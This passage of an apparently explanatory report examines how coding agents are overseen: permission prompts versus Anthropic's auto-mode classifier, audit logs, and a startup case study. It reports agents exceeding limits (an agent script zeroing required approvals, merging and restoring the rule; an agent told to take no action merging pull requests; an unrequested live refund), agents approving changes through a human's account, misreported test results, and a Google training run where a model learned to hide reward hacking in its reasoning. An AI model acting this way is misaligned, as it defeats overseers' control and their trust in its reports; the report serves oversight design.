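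An experiment in the same article measures attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

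Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053. The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

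Having a person approve each command in addition to using auto mode would have added only six catches. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than the shop's developer would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product and an agent that stops less often gets more use. The result shows that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how well a careful person would do if the agent asked about five risky actions instead of a hundred ordinary ones.

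Auto mode also did slightly worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test with 52 unauthorised actions from Anthropic's own sessions, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. It could make a similar mistake with the shop's original request, which authorises the agent to build a refund feature but not to issue a refund.

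Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

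Before that change, Claude Code asked for permission by default, and users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

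That is plausible, but the numbers have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, and may have worked this way from the start. More importantly, an interruption rate does not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists.

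Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study grouped its reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
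| To ask for missing passwords, keys or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A system in which the agent decides when to ask for help depends on the agent recognizing when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as planning mode may affect how often it stops. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping and the complexity of each task, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations. If Claude misjudges a task's complexity while working on it, it may make the same mistake when classifying it.

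The study covered one company's products from late 2025 to early 2026. It also examined individual actions by agents that other companies built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

### What an audit record needs

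*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed activity logs as one of three ways to make agents' behaviour visible, along with identifiers for agents and real-time monitoring. For the shop, a useful audit record would contain at least the following:

| Part of the record | Entry for order cancellation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The owner's original sentence and its date | What did the owner ask for? |
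| Confirmed requirements | "14 days after delivery", with the answer in which the owner settled it | What did the owner agree to? |
| Versions | The specification, the code, the model, the agent software, the instruction file and the permission settings | Which rules was the agent working from? |
| Actions | Every command, file and outside service the agent used, including attempts that the system blocked | Did anything happen that the code doesn't show? |
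| Test results | Which tests ran, on which version of the code, and when they finished | Did the merged code pass before the merge? |
| Approvals | Who decided, through which account, what they saw and any conditions they set | Did somebody with authority accept this? |

Specification files and trace links can supply part of this record, but only the list of actions would show the real refund.

The audit record needs to include versions because every other entry can go out of date. Suppose the developer approves the pull request on Monday, the agent adds another change on Tuesday, and the shop merges the code on Wednesday. An approval without a version would seem to cover Tuesday's change too. Permission settings also need versions. If the agent could use the payment account in March but not in June, someone looking into a March refund needs the March settings.

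A team also has to decide how long to keep the record and who may read it. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after about 30 days, but a customer may dispute a refund months later. A full log of actions is also sensitive because it can contain customers' names and the keys it is meant to protect. The shop should remove secrets before storing the log and keep the rest out of the public repository.

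### When an agent approves through a person's account

GitHub stores the account behind every approval as a record of who approved the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this evidence failed at Bashi AI, a London credit analysis software startup where Manji is technical lead. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its clients' data and controls changes to its software. To demonstrate that control, it planned to show that someone other than the author had approved every change.

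Three people worked on the code, and all of them used agents. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub login. One session reviewed the other engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed, and submitted approvals through that login. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one from Manji.

Manji studied the 786 pull requests that the company merged between July and October 2026, comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. For each merge, a script checked two things:

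1. Someone other than the author had approved the exact version that was merged, had done so before the merge, and had not replaced the approval with a later review. Approvals that GitHub had cancelled did not count.
2. The required test run on that version had started and finished successfully before the merge.

GitHub enforced the rule without interruption from 3 October, and all 263 merges into the main code, excluding automatic updates to outside libraries, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, markers on the change showed that another agent had helped write it, yet the merge was recorded as one person checking another's work.

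Manji had personally decided some of those 71 cases and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product, and an auditor would probably have assumed that the technical lead had approved them.

An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges, but agents also took part in the reviews. One engineer had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the findings and decided what to post. That engineer also approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and the company merged both changes without the fix.

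Manji's login also had permission to change the rules. On 29 September, before continuous enforcement began, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions gave little protection. An agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of 45 standing corrections that later sessions were supposed to follow, technical controls fully enforced only 3.

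Manji mainly proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals towards the requirement, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet tried these measures. Separate accounts alone would not be enough, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Since September 2026, GitHub's own Copilot reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards the requirement, so a team that wants a person's decision has to set its rules to require one.

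The evidence comes from one company with three engineers, where continuous enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% therefore doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But the cause, a shared login, could exist at any company whose agents work through employees' accounts. The same problem could easily arise in the shop if the freelance developer let an agent use their GitHub login.

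### What an agent leaves out of its own account

The simplest way to get a record of an agent's actions is to ask the agent for one, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the summaries agents write for users mention only a small fraction of their actions. Most omissions are harmless, since reviewers don't need to know about every file the agent opened. But an agent may also leave out actions that a reviewer would object to.

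A small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, shows how a model can learn to do this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. During training, terms related to reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a good score, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with such shortcuts rose by 26%.

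Over the course of training, the share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant. Google treats this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

These percentages describe a model's reasoning during training, so they don't apply to a coding agent's everyday reports to users. The finding still matters for audit records because a model can learn to stop mentioning a behaviour without stopping it, and someone who reads only the model's own account would think it had improved.

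The list of actions and the test results should therefore come from the software that runs the agent's commands, and the agent should not be able to edit either. At Bashi AI, a merge script misread the test status of four pull requests, and the company's change log, which agents helped to write, recorded all four as passing. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run before the merge. For the study, Manji checked every merge against GitHub's records instead of relying on the log.

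An agent's own account of its work is still worth keeping, because a reader can rarely tell from a list of commands why the agent ran them. If the shop's agent reports "I tested the refund button with a simulated payment" but the log shows a call to the live payment service, the developer has a reason to investigate.

### Complete records and effective oversight

A record can be complete, with an entry for everything that matters, without oversight being effective, and the reverse is also possible. Oversight is effective if somebody notices a harmful action and stops it or limits the damage. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, a perfect log would have listed every dangerous command with the tester's name and the time. It would also have shown 910 approvals, all by people who could have refused.

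Real logs are also long. If the shop's agent takes 300 actions in a day and the developer spends 20 seconds on each, reading the log takes 100 minutes, and most entries will be file searches. A short list would be more useful. It could include any action that touched money, customers' data, passwords or permission settings, and anything the system blocked. The agent should not choose what goes on the list. For the refund, one line would be enough: "Live payment service: $20 refunded to a customer who did not ask for it."

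Developers seem to want control over agents as well as a record of their actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would make them give agents more freedom, and 175 people gave usable answers. Among them, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted ways to undo or contain its mistakes. One respondent asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

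Limiting the agent's access would have helped most with the mistaken refund. With a log, the developer might find the refund the next morning and the owner could ask the customer to return the money, but the customer might not. If the agent had only had a test key, the same command would have moved no real money, even if nobody had read the approval prompt or the log.
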